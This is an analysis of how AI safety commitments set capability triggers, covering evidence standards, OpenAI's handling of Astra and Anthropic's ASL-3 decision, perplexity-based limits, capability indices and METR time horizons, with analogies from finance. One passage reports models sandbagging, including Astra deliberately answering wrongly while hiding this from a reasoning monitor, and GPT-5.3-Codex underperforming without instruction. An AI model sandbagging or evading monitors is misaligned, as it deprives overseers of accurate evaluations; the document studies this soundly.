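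The gap amounts to about three attempts. Three runs of 34 tasks make 102 attempts, so the two scores correspond to about 92 and 89 successes. Treating all 102 attempts as independent reduces the standard error of the difference to about 4.5 points, which is still larger than the gap. Even that figure is too low, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. A task-by-task comparison might be more sensitive, but the system card reports only the totals.

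Technical problems also kept OpenAI from running six tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored about 77 percent if it had failed all six and about 92 percent if it had solved them all. The missing tasks could have changed the result by five times the gap between the models.

OpenAI may still have been right to rate the new model High, since the rise from 8 to 12 scenarios on Cyber Range is better evidence of a real change. But if the rating depended on a threshold between 87 and 90, the test was not precise enough to show whether either model was above or below it. Reliably separating two such scores would take roughly 900 tasks.

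Few developers will write 900 tasks, but a trigger can specify how to handle the uncertainty that remains. For example:

> The developer runs the model once on each of the 400 tasks in the published list. A refusal, or a task that fails to run, counts as a success. The trigger is met unless the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is below 80 percent.

With 400 tasks, the developer can clear a model that solves 304 or fewer, which is 76 percent. With only 34 tasks, the model would have to solve 22 or fewer, about 65 percent, because a small test leaves more doubt. The developer therefore has a reason to pay for a large test. The incentive reverses if the trigger requires the *lower* end of the interval to be above 80 percent. A model could then solve 31 of 34 tasks without meeting the trigger, so the developer would have a reason to keep the test small.

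How refusals are scored can by itself determine whether a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63 percent on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, for which the indicative threshold was 80 percent. Astra had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as successes, as it does when judging thresholds, the score rose to 90 percent.

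### How sure somebody has to be

The choice between the two ends of the interval is a choice of evidence standard. Three standards cover most of the wording in use:

- **Shown to have.** The trigger is met once the evidence establishes that the model has the capability. If the evidence is poor, the developer carries on.
- **More likely than not.** The trigger is met once the probability passes 50 percent. Courts use this standard for most civil claims.
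- **Cannot rule out.** The trigger is met unless the evidence establishes that the model lacks the capability. If the evidence is poor, the developer has to act.

Suppose the pass mark on CVE-Bench were 88 percent. The 95 percent intervals run from about 76 to 96 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex and from about 72 to 95 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. Neither model passes under "shown to have", because both intervals start below 88, but both pass under "cannot rule out", because both intervals end above it. Only the middle standard separates them. OpenAI said "cannot rule out" about GPT-5.3-Codex, but if it had also applied that standard to the sampling error, it could not have used this test to clear GPT-5.2-Codex.

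Sampling error causes less of the doubt than the gap between the test and the capability it stands for. A model could score 100 percent on a test of 10,000 web flaws, and people could still be unsure whether it could take down a bank. The capability can't be calculated from the score, so the commitment has to specify who bears the burden of proof. The early commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that OpenAI had specified no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework therefore "isn’t much of a commitment".

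### Claude Opus 4

*Activating ASL3 protections* explains that, by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company had to apply stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. This rule is a form of "cannot rule out" with a margin added, since a model just below the threshold would still need the safeguards.

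The capability was help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the ASL-3 protections. It had not yet determined whether Opus 4 did, but applied them anyway. The protections included filters that block weapons-related answers and more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that the model had not technically passed the threshold but that Anthropic could not rule it out.

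So Opus 4 met the trigger if the standard is "cannot rule out", but not if it is "shown to have". Anthropic gave no probability in its announcement, so outsiders can't apply the middle standard.

It is less clear whether Anthropic was meeting its commitment or exceeding it. The company called its decision proactive and noted that its policy allowed it to use more protection than it was sure a model needed. But the policy, as Anthropic summarised it in the same announcement, required the protections if the company had not determined that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold. There was little reason to argue about this while the protections were in place, but it would matter if Anthropic wanted to remove them, which it said it might do if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. A company can drop a voluntary precaution at any time, but it must show that the model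 is far enough below the threshold before lifting a required one.

Acting on a doubt also had fairly small drawbacks in this case. Anthropic expected the filters to add moderate computing costs and mistakenly block some harmless questions. Stopping work on a model has far larger drawbacks, and OpenAI faced that possibility the following year.

### Astra and the instruction to halt

OpenAI's instruction to halt development of a Critical model applies until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI first used this instruction with Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the unreleased model. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet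 the threshold.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in in July | Paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| August 18 | Reported that some training and testing of Astra met the requirements, that many other workloads remained paused, and that its largest planned training run was on hold |
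| August 28 | Restarted the large training run |
| September 1 | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

When the halt should have begun depends on the evidence standard, and the framework doesn't specify one for the instruction to halt. The framework's table describes what a model "can" do. Read literally, that means the halt should have begun when Astra first had the ability, whether or not anyone knew. The clairvoyant could name that day, but nobody at OpenAI could have acted on it.

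If the standard is "cannot rule out", OpenAI was required to halt development from August 6 or 7. OpenAI had used this standard six months earlier to rate GPT-5.3-Codex High, which is a reason to expect it here too. But OpenAI did not halt development in August. It wrote on August 7 that it was taking steps so that "further development of this model happens safely and securely". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, but the word in the framework is "halt". According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman used a looser phrase, writing that the company had always said it would "take action" if capabilities outpaced safety.

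The two-week pause doesn't settle the matter either. Fortune (2026) and OpenAI's September announcement both link it to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. It said the pause was in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Smaller-scale training continued.

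If the halt required a finding that Astra *had* the capability, it began on September 1. By then OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient, so there was nothing left to halt. OpenAI had restarted the large run four days before that date and released the model two days after it.

OpenAI has two decent arguments that it complied. The first is that the framework has a separate passage on models "forecasted to reach" Critical, which calls for additional safeguards during development and doesn't mention a halt. Saying that a model *may* be Critical looks more like a forecast than a finding, and OpenAI did add safeguards in August. The second is that the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards, even if they aren't yet in place. On August 7 OpenAI listed isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption of the weights and monitoring of every application in which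 Astra could act. If that list amounted to a Critical standard, the halt could have begun and ended on the same day.

A critic could answer that a list in a blog post isn't a standard. The framework has an appendix of safeguards for High models but nothing comparable for Critical ones. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on August 18 it was still only planning a revision. The rule in the framework's first version might have been easier to apply. It allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after mitigations (OpenAI, 2023), so the company would have had to rate Astra again with its safeguards in place.

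The argument from the passage on forecasts seems the best of these, and on balance OpenAI can defend what it did. But on OpenAI's reading, the instruction does little to constrain a developer, because the developer decides when to make a finding and can finish the safeguards first. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it delayed its finding to do this, but a trigger shouldn't reward a company for delaying.

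OpenAI was less lenient with itself over the finding, which depended largely on whether Astra could exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". According to OpenAI, Astra produced a working exploit for a widely used browser in 29 hours. OpenAI's experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to defeat the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company wanting to avoid the finding could have argued that the systems were neither "many" nor "hardened". OpenAI wrote that it now "believed" Astra met the threshold, which sounds like a standard of proof closer to "more likely than not" than to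 "shown to have".

### What counts as ruling out

A "cannot rule out" trigger appeals to drafters because nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous. Anthropic could protect Opus 4 without first establishing that it would help somebody build a weapon. But people can still dispute what evidence is enough to rule a capability out. If the phrase is read literally, no evidence is enough, since OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

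Companies routinely rule capabilities out. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical in biology because it scored below the indicative thresholds on four tests of biological design. For three of the tests, OpenAI wrote that setting a threshold was "difficult" and that its choices drew on a survey of 14 outside experts. The fourth test involves predicting how well variants of a virus shell will package their contents. Astra scored 0.528, below the preliminary threshold of 0.600. Someone who thought the threshold should be 0.500 would say that OpenAI had not ruled the capability out, and the two would again be disagreeing about a proxy, as they would under any other standard.

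A low score can also mislead. On a protein test that OpenAI was about to retire, Astra scored zero, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6 percent. Astra seems very unlikely to understand less about proteins than Sol, so the zero probably reflects a fault in the test or in how Astra approached it.

The model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly if it tried. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it held back in its real evaluations. But OpenAI reported in February that the research group Apollo had found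 that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on science questions without any explicit reason to.

Tests that a dangerous model would pass and a safe one would fail are becoming scarce. By September OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench and its capture-the-flag puzzles because models had saturated them, scoring too close to the maximum to be told apart. Seven months earlier, passing those tests had been a necessary condition for High. In February GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, and Astra solved nine out of ten. Harder tests take a lot of specialist time. If two specialists each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks to provide a human score for comparison, they will spend 3,200 hours in total, and the next model may saturate the test before they finish.

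Under a "cannot rule out" standard, each test that saturates leaves a developer with one less way to show that its models lack the capability, and in time every new frontier model will meet the trigger. That is tolerable when the required response is a filter, and OpenAI already routinely treats its main models as High in biology. But if the response is an open-ended halt, the developer could never develop another model, and it will be tempted to accept weaker evidence as enough to rule the capability out.

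A drafter could make the stricter standard less burdensome by limiting the halt. For example, the developer might have to stop all training of a model for 30 days from the day it can't rule the capability out, and longer if it then finds that the model more likely than not has the capability. OpenAI made its finding about Astra 25 days after its first announcement about the model, so a 30-day halt would have covered the whole period of doubt. Before anyone tests the model, the commitment would also have to list the results that count as ruling the capability out. Otherwise the developer could rule it out on the second day by choosing a test that the model fails.

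## Choosing the source of the measurement

Listing in advance the results that would clear a model helps only if both sides accept where the results come from. For example, many rents rise each year with an official price index, and landlords and tenants seldom argue about the figure. A statistical office publishes it on a known date, using a method that anyone can read. Neither party works there, the office will probably still exist in ten years, and a tenant can't lower the index by changing what they buy.

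A safety trigger needs a source with much the same qualities. The method has to stay fixed, or a new figure may reflect a new method rather than a more capable model. If several developers make the same commitment, their figures must be comparable. Someone other than the developer should produce the figure, or at least be able to reproduce it. The scale needs room above the scores of current models, and the source has to last as long as the commitment. A developer should not be able to change the figure without also changing the danger.

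No measure of AI capability does well on all six criteria, partly because the criteria conflict. Outsiders can easily rerun a public test, but its questions end up in training data. A private test avoids that problem, but readers have to trust whoever holds it. In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about one candidate measure, using internal figures of a kind companies rarely release.

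### Pretraining loss and the common limits

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 50 percent, that token adds −ln 0.5, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of loss). At 90 percent it adds only 0.11, so a lower loss means better prediction. Another name for this average is log-perplexity, because perplexity is *e*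 raised to the power of the average.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gave the company's figures and argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, while other methods mainly make use of it. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and to use it in shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent for the correct token, and a loss of 0.70 to about 50 percent.

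His proposal is close to an if-then commitment. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, after which further limits would follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

Pachocki has not specified either condition. He expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not say that the first limit should be there. The milestone also needs its own test, since developers could agree that they had reached the limit and still dispute whether a new monitor was a "successor" or just an update.

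One advantage of loss as a source is that a developer can measure it before anyone has turned the model into a product. Loss also has plenty of room to fall, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

But negotiators may have little time to agree on a limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace but less than five months at the new one.

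### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The main one is that loss ignores everything a model learns after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the comparisons Kaplan used, in which the losses are OpenAI's and the capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

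| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 show the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A trigger based on loss would barely have registered the arrival of models that reason before they answer.

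According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model with a low loss is at least fairly capable, but that a model with a high loss isn't necessarily weak. A low loss could therefore fire a trigger, but a high loss could not establish that a model is below the trigger's threshold.

His other two objections are about how developers would respond. A cap on pretraining would give them a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, perhaps by training a smaller model and optimising it harder, which could be less safe. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, so the first model after the limit was lifted might be a large jump. Zach Stein-Perlman raised similar worries in a LessWrong comment and said he would rather cap computing power or make companies wait before deploying a model.

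*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned that lawmakers were assuming progress would come from larger pretraining runs just as companies turned to reasoning. California's computing-power threshold at least counts the operations used in later training, while pretraining loss leaves out their effect.

A limit on loss might cut the pace of progress roughly in half. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked at 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, their scores on the public version of the capability index rose by about 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. At the fixed-loss rate, a limit agreed today would in two years admit models about 14 points stronger than it does now.

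Ivanov doubts that the estimate transfers neatly to the leading closed models, especially if a cap left post-training as one of the few ways to improve. Companies would then presumably put more effort into post-training, and the gains at a fixed loss could be larger. Halving the pace could still be worthwhile, but a commitment meant to trigger at a certain level of danger would need a new threshold every year.

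### One text, two tokenizers

The LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026) raised a simpler problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Anthropic's produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Pachocki's figures are averages per token, and shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a fixed limit than equally good models from OpenAI.

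Suppose two models read the same 800-character text and each has a total loss of 200 nats, so they predict it equally well. Their developers have agreed to stop if the loss falls below 0.70 nats per token.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 200 nats | 200 nats |
| Number of tokens | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 200/250 = 0.80 | 200/320 = 0.625 |
| Below the limit of 0.70? | No | Yes |
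| Loss per character | 200/800 = 0.25 | 200/800 = 0.25 |

Only B's developer has to stop, because of how B's tokenizer splits words. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* uses an equivalent method, which multiplies a model's loss per token by its token count and divides the result by the other model's token count. For B, that gives 0.625 × 320/250, or 0.80, the same as for A.

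Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, who defended Pachocki's idea online, replied that it was not yet a specific proposal and that the adjustment wasn't hard. The models' figures are easy to adjust, but the limit needs converting too. If the limit of 0.70 is measured in A's tokens, it becomes 0.70 × 250/800, or about 0.22 nats per character, and neither model has crossed it. If it is measured in B's tokens, it becomes 0.28, and both have. Developers who agree on "0.70" and leave the units for later will still have to negotiate the limit, so they should state it in nats per character from the start.

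Comparisons within one company can have the same fault. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the new tokenizer the company introduced with GPT-4o.

### What the correction leaves open

The developers still have to agree on which text to use for measuring loss. Anthropic and OpenAI each used their own data, so Kaplan says only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared. OpenAI used a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has objected that newer models train more heavily on code, which could make progress look faster than it is. Ivanov's results barely changed when he used web pages instead of code, so this objection may not matter much, though he could test only open models.

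The people writing a commitment also have to specify the measurement procedure. *Rethinking Perplexity* (February 2026) finds that input length biases the result. Testers usually slide a window of fixed length along the text and average the losses, so the commitment should state the window and how much earlier text the model can see. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate of two models can have the higher loss, because a more confident model gets the lower loss only if its accuracy has risen enough to match.

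A developer facing a limit could also cheat by making its model look worse, whereas people who run benchmarks usually watch for inflated scores. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z because it assigns that text a probability of zero. A much subtler change would also work. If a model assigns a probability of two in a billion to one token in a 1,000-token text, that token alone adds 20 nats to the total loss, which raises the average by about 0.02. This would move a model at 0.69 back above 0.70, and no user would notice.

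Stein-Perlman thinks manipulation of this kind would be easy. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most measures, but accepts that deliberate sabotage on a known text would be trivial. An outside body could make sabotage harder by using a secret text that it wrote after the models finished training. But it would need to run the pretrained models itself, which companies seldom allow.

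### A capability index instead

Kaplan proposed replacing the single limit with three measurements: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. His example of a capability score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. The scores for GPT-4o and o3 come from Anthropic's version of the index.

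The index borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, which puts students who sat different exams on one scale. Each model gets an ability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the score rises towards 100 percent as ability increases. A computer finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the known results. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that this makes it possible to estimate a model's ability from any subset of the benchmarks. Testers can therefore add harder benchmarks as models saturate the old ones and keep using the same scale.

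The index covers what pretraining loss misses and leaves room to score stronger models. But because all the results are fitted together, a new benchmark or a batch of new results can change the scores of models that haven't changed, so a commitment's threshold of 155 may not mean the same thing in the next edition of the index.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so whether it met a trigger set at 155 would depend on the evidence standard. Nor can a reader tell from a single score which abilities produced it. Two models at 155 could differ greatly in their knowledge of viruses, so the index is a reasonable source for a commitment about the general pace of AI but a poor one for a commitment about biological weapons.

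Epoch AI has no stake in whether Anthropic meets a threshold, but Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index includes internal tests that outsiders can't rerun. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that Kaplan's post gives an unreleased Anthropic model a score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2. Nobody outside the company can check the higher figure. A commitment that names the index should specify whose version it means.

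Kaplan's measure of how much AI speeds up research is even harder to make independent of the developer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed tracking the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. All three depend on company records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help its competitors, which is a fair reason, but readers still can't reproduce the conclusion. Kaplan would address this by placing outside auditors inside the companies.

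Reputable independent sources can also disagree. Epoch AI finds that progress on its index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and that progress on METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent that October. If a developer had promised to act when progress sped up by 50 percent, the index would have met the trigger but the time horizon would not.

### When models outgrow the tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

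METR's estimate of how long a task a model can complete is an attractive basis for a trigger. Readers can understand "a model can complete tasks that take a skilled programmer a working week" more easily than 0.70 nats or 155 points, and METR doesn't sell the models. But the estimate is limited by the longest tasks in the set, and long tasks are expensive because somebody has to pay skilled people to do them.

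In early 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 98 hours, and warned that the model had nearly saturated METR's tasks. If a commitment had set a threshold of 40 hours, METR could not have said whether the model had reached it. The trigger would have fired if the commitment said "cannot rule out", but not if it said "shown to have".

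Better tasks narrow the interval, but they also change the measure. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks that January, its estimate for the same model, GPT-5, rose from a little over two hours to about three and a half. A three-hour trigger would have been met because METR had improved its test. The measure has since changed again. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), from November, reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would reach 40 hours in about two months.

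Before adopting a threshold, a drafter can check whether METR has enough long tasks to measure it. If few of the tasks take people longer than 40 hours, METR can't confidently tell whether a model has met a 40-hour trigger, and a 400-hour trigger would be useless. The commitment should also specify that the trigger is met if METR reports that a model is beyond the range it can measure. If that counted as a missing result, a developer could avoid its commitment because its model was too capable to test.

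### Argentina's growth figures

Financial contracts have relied on outside measurements for much longer than AI commitments have, and their drafters have met most of these problems. In 2005, after defaulting on its debt, Argentina gave creditors securities that paid out when the economy did better than forecast. The economic data came from INDEC, the national statistics agency, which belonged to the government that would have to pay.

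Statisticians calculate real growth by valuing each year's output at the prices of a chosen base year. In 2014 INDEC changed its base year from 1993 to 2004. Earlier estimates using the old base year had put growth in 2013 well above the forecast of roughly 3.2 percent. With the new base year, growth was about 3 percent, slightly below the forecast, and Argentina decided that it owed nothing for that year.

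The drafters had expected the base year to change and included a formula for rescaling the forecast, but the two sides disagreed about how to apply it. The investors said the rescaling lowered the growth rate the economy had to beat. Under Argentina's calculation, growth fell short of the required rate. In *Palladian Partners v Argentina* (2023), the High Court in London ruled for the investors, which left Argentina owing about €1.3 billion. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision the following year.

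Drafters can foresee that a source will change and still end up in a dispute. These drafters had written a rule for this event, but settling what it meant took about ten years and two courts. A worked example under the formula, with invented figures for two consecutive years, would have shown which calculation they intended.

### A setting on a leaderboard

A source can also give two different results on the same day. Polymarket runs regular questions on which company has the best AI model, and it based the August 2025 question on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. The leaderboard could show scores with or without "style control", an adjustment for voters' tendency to prefer long and nicely formatted answers.

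OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and it ranked first on the leaderboard the site displayed, which used adjusted scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on unadjusted scores. Polymarket's rules specified the unadjusted score, so OpenAI's odds fell sharply even though it led the displayed ranking.

Naming the setting was important. If Polymarket's rules had referred only to "the top model on the leaderboard", each side could have produced a screenshot supporting its case. The rules were weaker on a permanent shutdown of the leaderboard, because they called for another source without naming one. Traders would then have had to argue about which leaderboard to use, knowing which company was ahead on each.

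### How LIBOR ended

LIBOR, an interest rate that lenders once used in contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars, shows why a contract needs a fallback in case its source of measurement fails. Every day a panel of large banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow from one another, and the average set the payments on mortgages, derivatives and other contracts. Some banks submitted false estimates to help their own trades. Actual borrowing of this kind had also become rare, so even honest banks were often guessing. In 2017 the British regulator announced that it would stop compelling banks to take part after 2021.

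Many older contracts had a fallback, but their drafters had planned for a computer failure of a day or two. Typically, somebody would telephone a few banks for quotes, and if that failed, the last published rate would continue to apply. With LIBOR gone permanently, keeping the last published rate would have turned a variable-rate loan into a fixed-rate one for the rest of its term.

Regulators and the industry spent years replacing these clauses, and some features of the new ones carry over to AI. The new clauses listed replacement rates in order, so nobody had to negotiate when LIBOR ended. They also corrected for the difference between the old rate and the new one. The main dollar replacement, SOFR, is based on actual overnight loans backed by government bonds and usually runs lower than LIBOR did, so most contracts add a fixed margin. For three-month LIBOR, the margin is 0.26161 percentage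 points, the median difference between the two rates over five years.

The third feature is that the new clauses took effect if the regulator declared that LIBOR no longer represented the market, even if somebody was still publishing it. Similarly, testers can keep reporting scores of 97 and 98 percent on a saturated benchmark long after those scores have stopped being informative.

### A clause for the source

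A commitment that used METR's time horizon could address these problems in a few sentences. The threshold and task set name here are invented.

> The trigger is met if METR's central estimate of the model's 50 percent time horizon is 40 hours or more, using Task Set A as published on January 1, 2027. It is also met if METR states that the model is beyond the range it can measure, or if the developer has not given METR the access it needs within 30 days of METR's request. A corrected estimate replaces the earlier one from the day METR publishes it, and does not put the developer in breach for anything it did before. If METR stops using Task Set A, the parties use its next task set and multiply the threshold by the median ratio of new to old estimates for the last five models measured on both. For example, if the ratios are 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.6, the median is 1.3 and the threshold becomes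 52 hours. If METR stops publishing time horizons, the trigger is met at a score of 185 on the last edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index published before this commitment. If neither source is available for 90 days, the trigger counts as met until the parties agree on another source.

The date matters as much as the name, because "METR's time horizon" has already meant several different things. The rule on access is there because METR can't measure a model it can't run. Without it, a developer could keep its most capable model internal, decline METR's request for access, and stay below the threshold because no measurement exists.

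Other rules on corrections would also be reasonable. Some contracts use only the first published figure, which is final but may be wrong. Others accept any later revision, though statistical agencies sometimes revise growth figures for years. Under this clause, a developer whose estimate is corrected from 38 to 43 hours has to respond from the day of the correction. If the estimate is corrected from 43 to 38, the developer can stop responding, and nobody has to settle whether the first figure was reasonable.

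The conversion is rough. Ratios differ between models, just as the gap between LIBOR and SOFR varied from month to month, so the median will be slightly wrong for almost every model. But the parties agree to it before they know whom it favours. The switch to the index is cruder, since nobody can say that 40 hours equals 185 points. A drafter should choose the index figure by looking at models that have both measurements.

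The final fallback is severe, because a developer could meet the trigger just because two small research groups had run out of money. This gives developers a reason to keep the groups funded or agree on a replacement early, though a group that depends on developers for money is less independent. The risk seems acceptable if the response is an extra round of testing, but if it is a halt, the drafter should add a third and fourth source before resorting to the final fallback.

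## Who decides whether the trigger has been met

The clause about METR's time horizon specifies a source, a number and several fallbacks, but not who settles disputes. Under the clause, the trigger is met if METR goes 30 days without "the access it needs". Suppose METR asks for a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous tasks, and the developer offers only the version its customers use. METR thinks it needed the unrestricted version, and the developer thinks the customer version was enough.

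Someone has to find the facts (what METR asked for and what it got), interpret the text (whether that was the access it needed), and order the response if the answer requires one. Finding the facts takes access and technical skill, interpreting the text takes a careful reader with nothing to gain, and ordering a response takes power over the company. The two sides in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex disagreed largely about interpretation, so better tests alone would not have ended it.

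### A company judging its own model

At OpenAI, all three jobs stay inside the company. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, then either determines whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for more research. It recommends safeguards to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or their designee. Leadership makes every final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.

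The Safety Advisory Group's review of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 shows the process at its best. OpenAI planned to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone retrain it and make it impossible to recall, so its staff first tested what an attacker could do with it. They trained the model further on biology and hacking, and compared it with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High in both fields. Outside experts commented on the method. The group concluded that even the retrained model had not reached High, and OpenAI released the weights. Outsiders could then repeat the work and check the conclusion instead of relying on OpenAI's account, as they would have to with a closed model, but by then it was too late to change it.

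The arrangement offers less protection when leadership wants a different answer. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and OpenAI states in the framework that the group cannot "filibuster", because leadership can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. Employees can also request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so leadership would find it hard to overrule the group without staff noticing. People outside the company have no right to review or reverse decisions, or to request any of this information.

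### A vote by people with money at stake

Polymarket settles contested questions by a vote among people who hold UMA's digital token. A user first proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750, which they lose if the answer proves wrong. If nobody objects within about two hours, the answer stands. If users object to two proposals in a row, the question goes to the token holders, whose votes count in proportion to the tokens they have staked. Those who vote with the majority earn a reward, and the others lose a small part of their stake. In theory, voters who can't coordinate will expect one another to vote for the true answer, so voting for it is their safest choice.

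In early 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine would agree to President Trump's minerals deal before April. Traders exchanged about $7 million. Trump said in March that the two countries would sign soon, but they had not concluded a deal when a user proposed resolving the market as "Yes". Others objected, and the question went to a vote of token holders. Polymarket had issued a clarification that pointed to "No", but the token holders chose "Yes" in the last week of March, and "Yes" shares that had recently cost about nine cents paid out a dollar. The governments signed a deal on April 30. Polymarket admitted that the result contradicted its clarification but refused refunds, saying the market had not failed.

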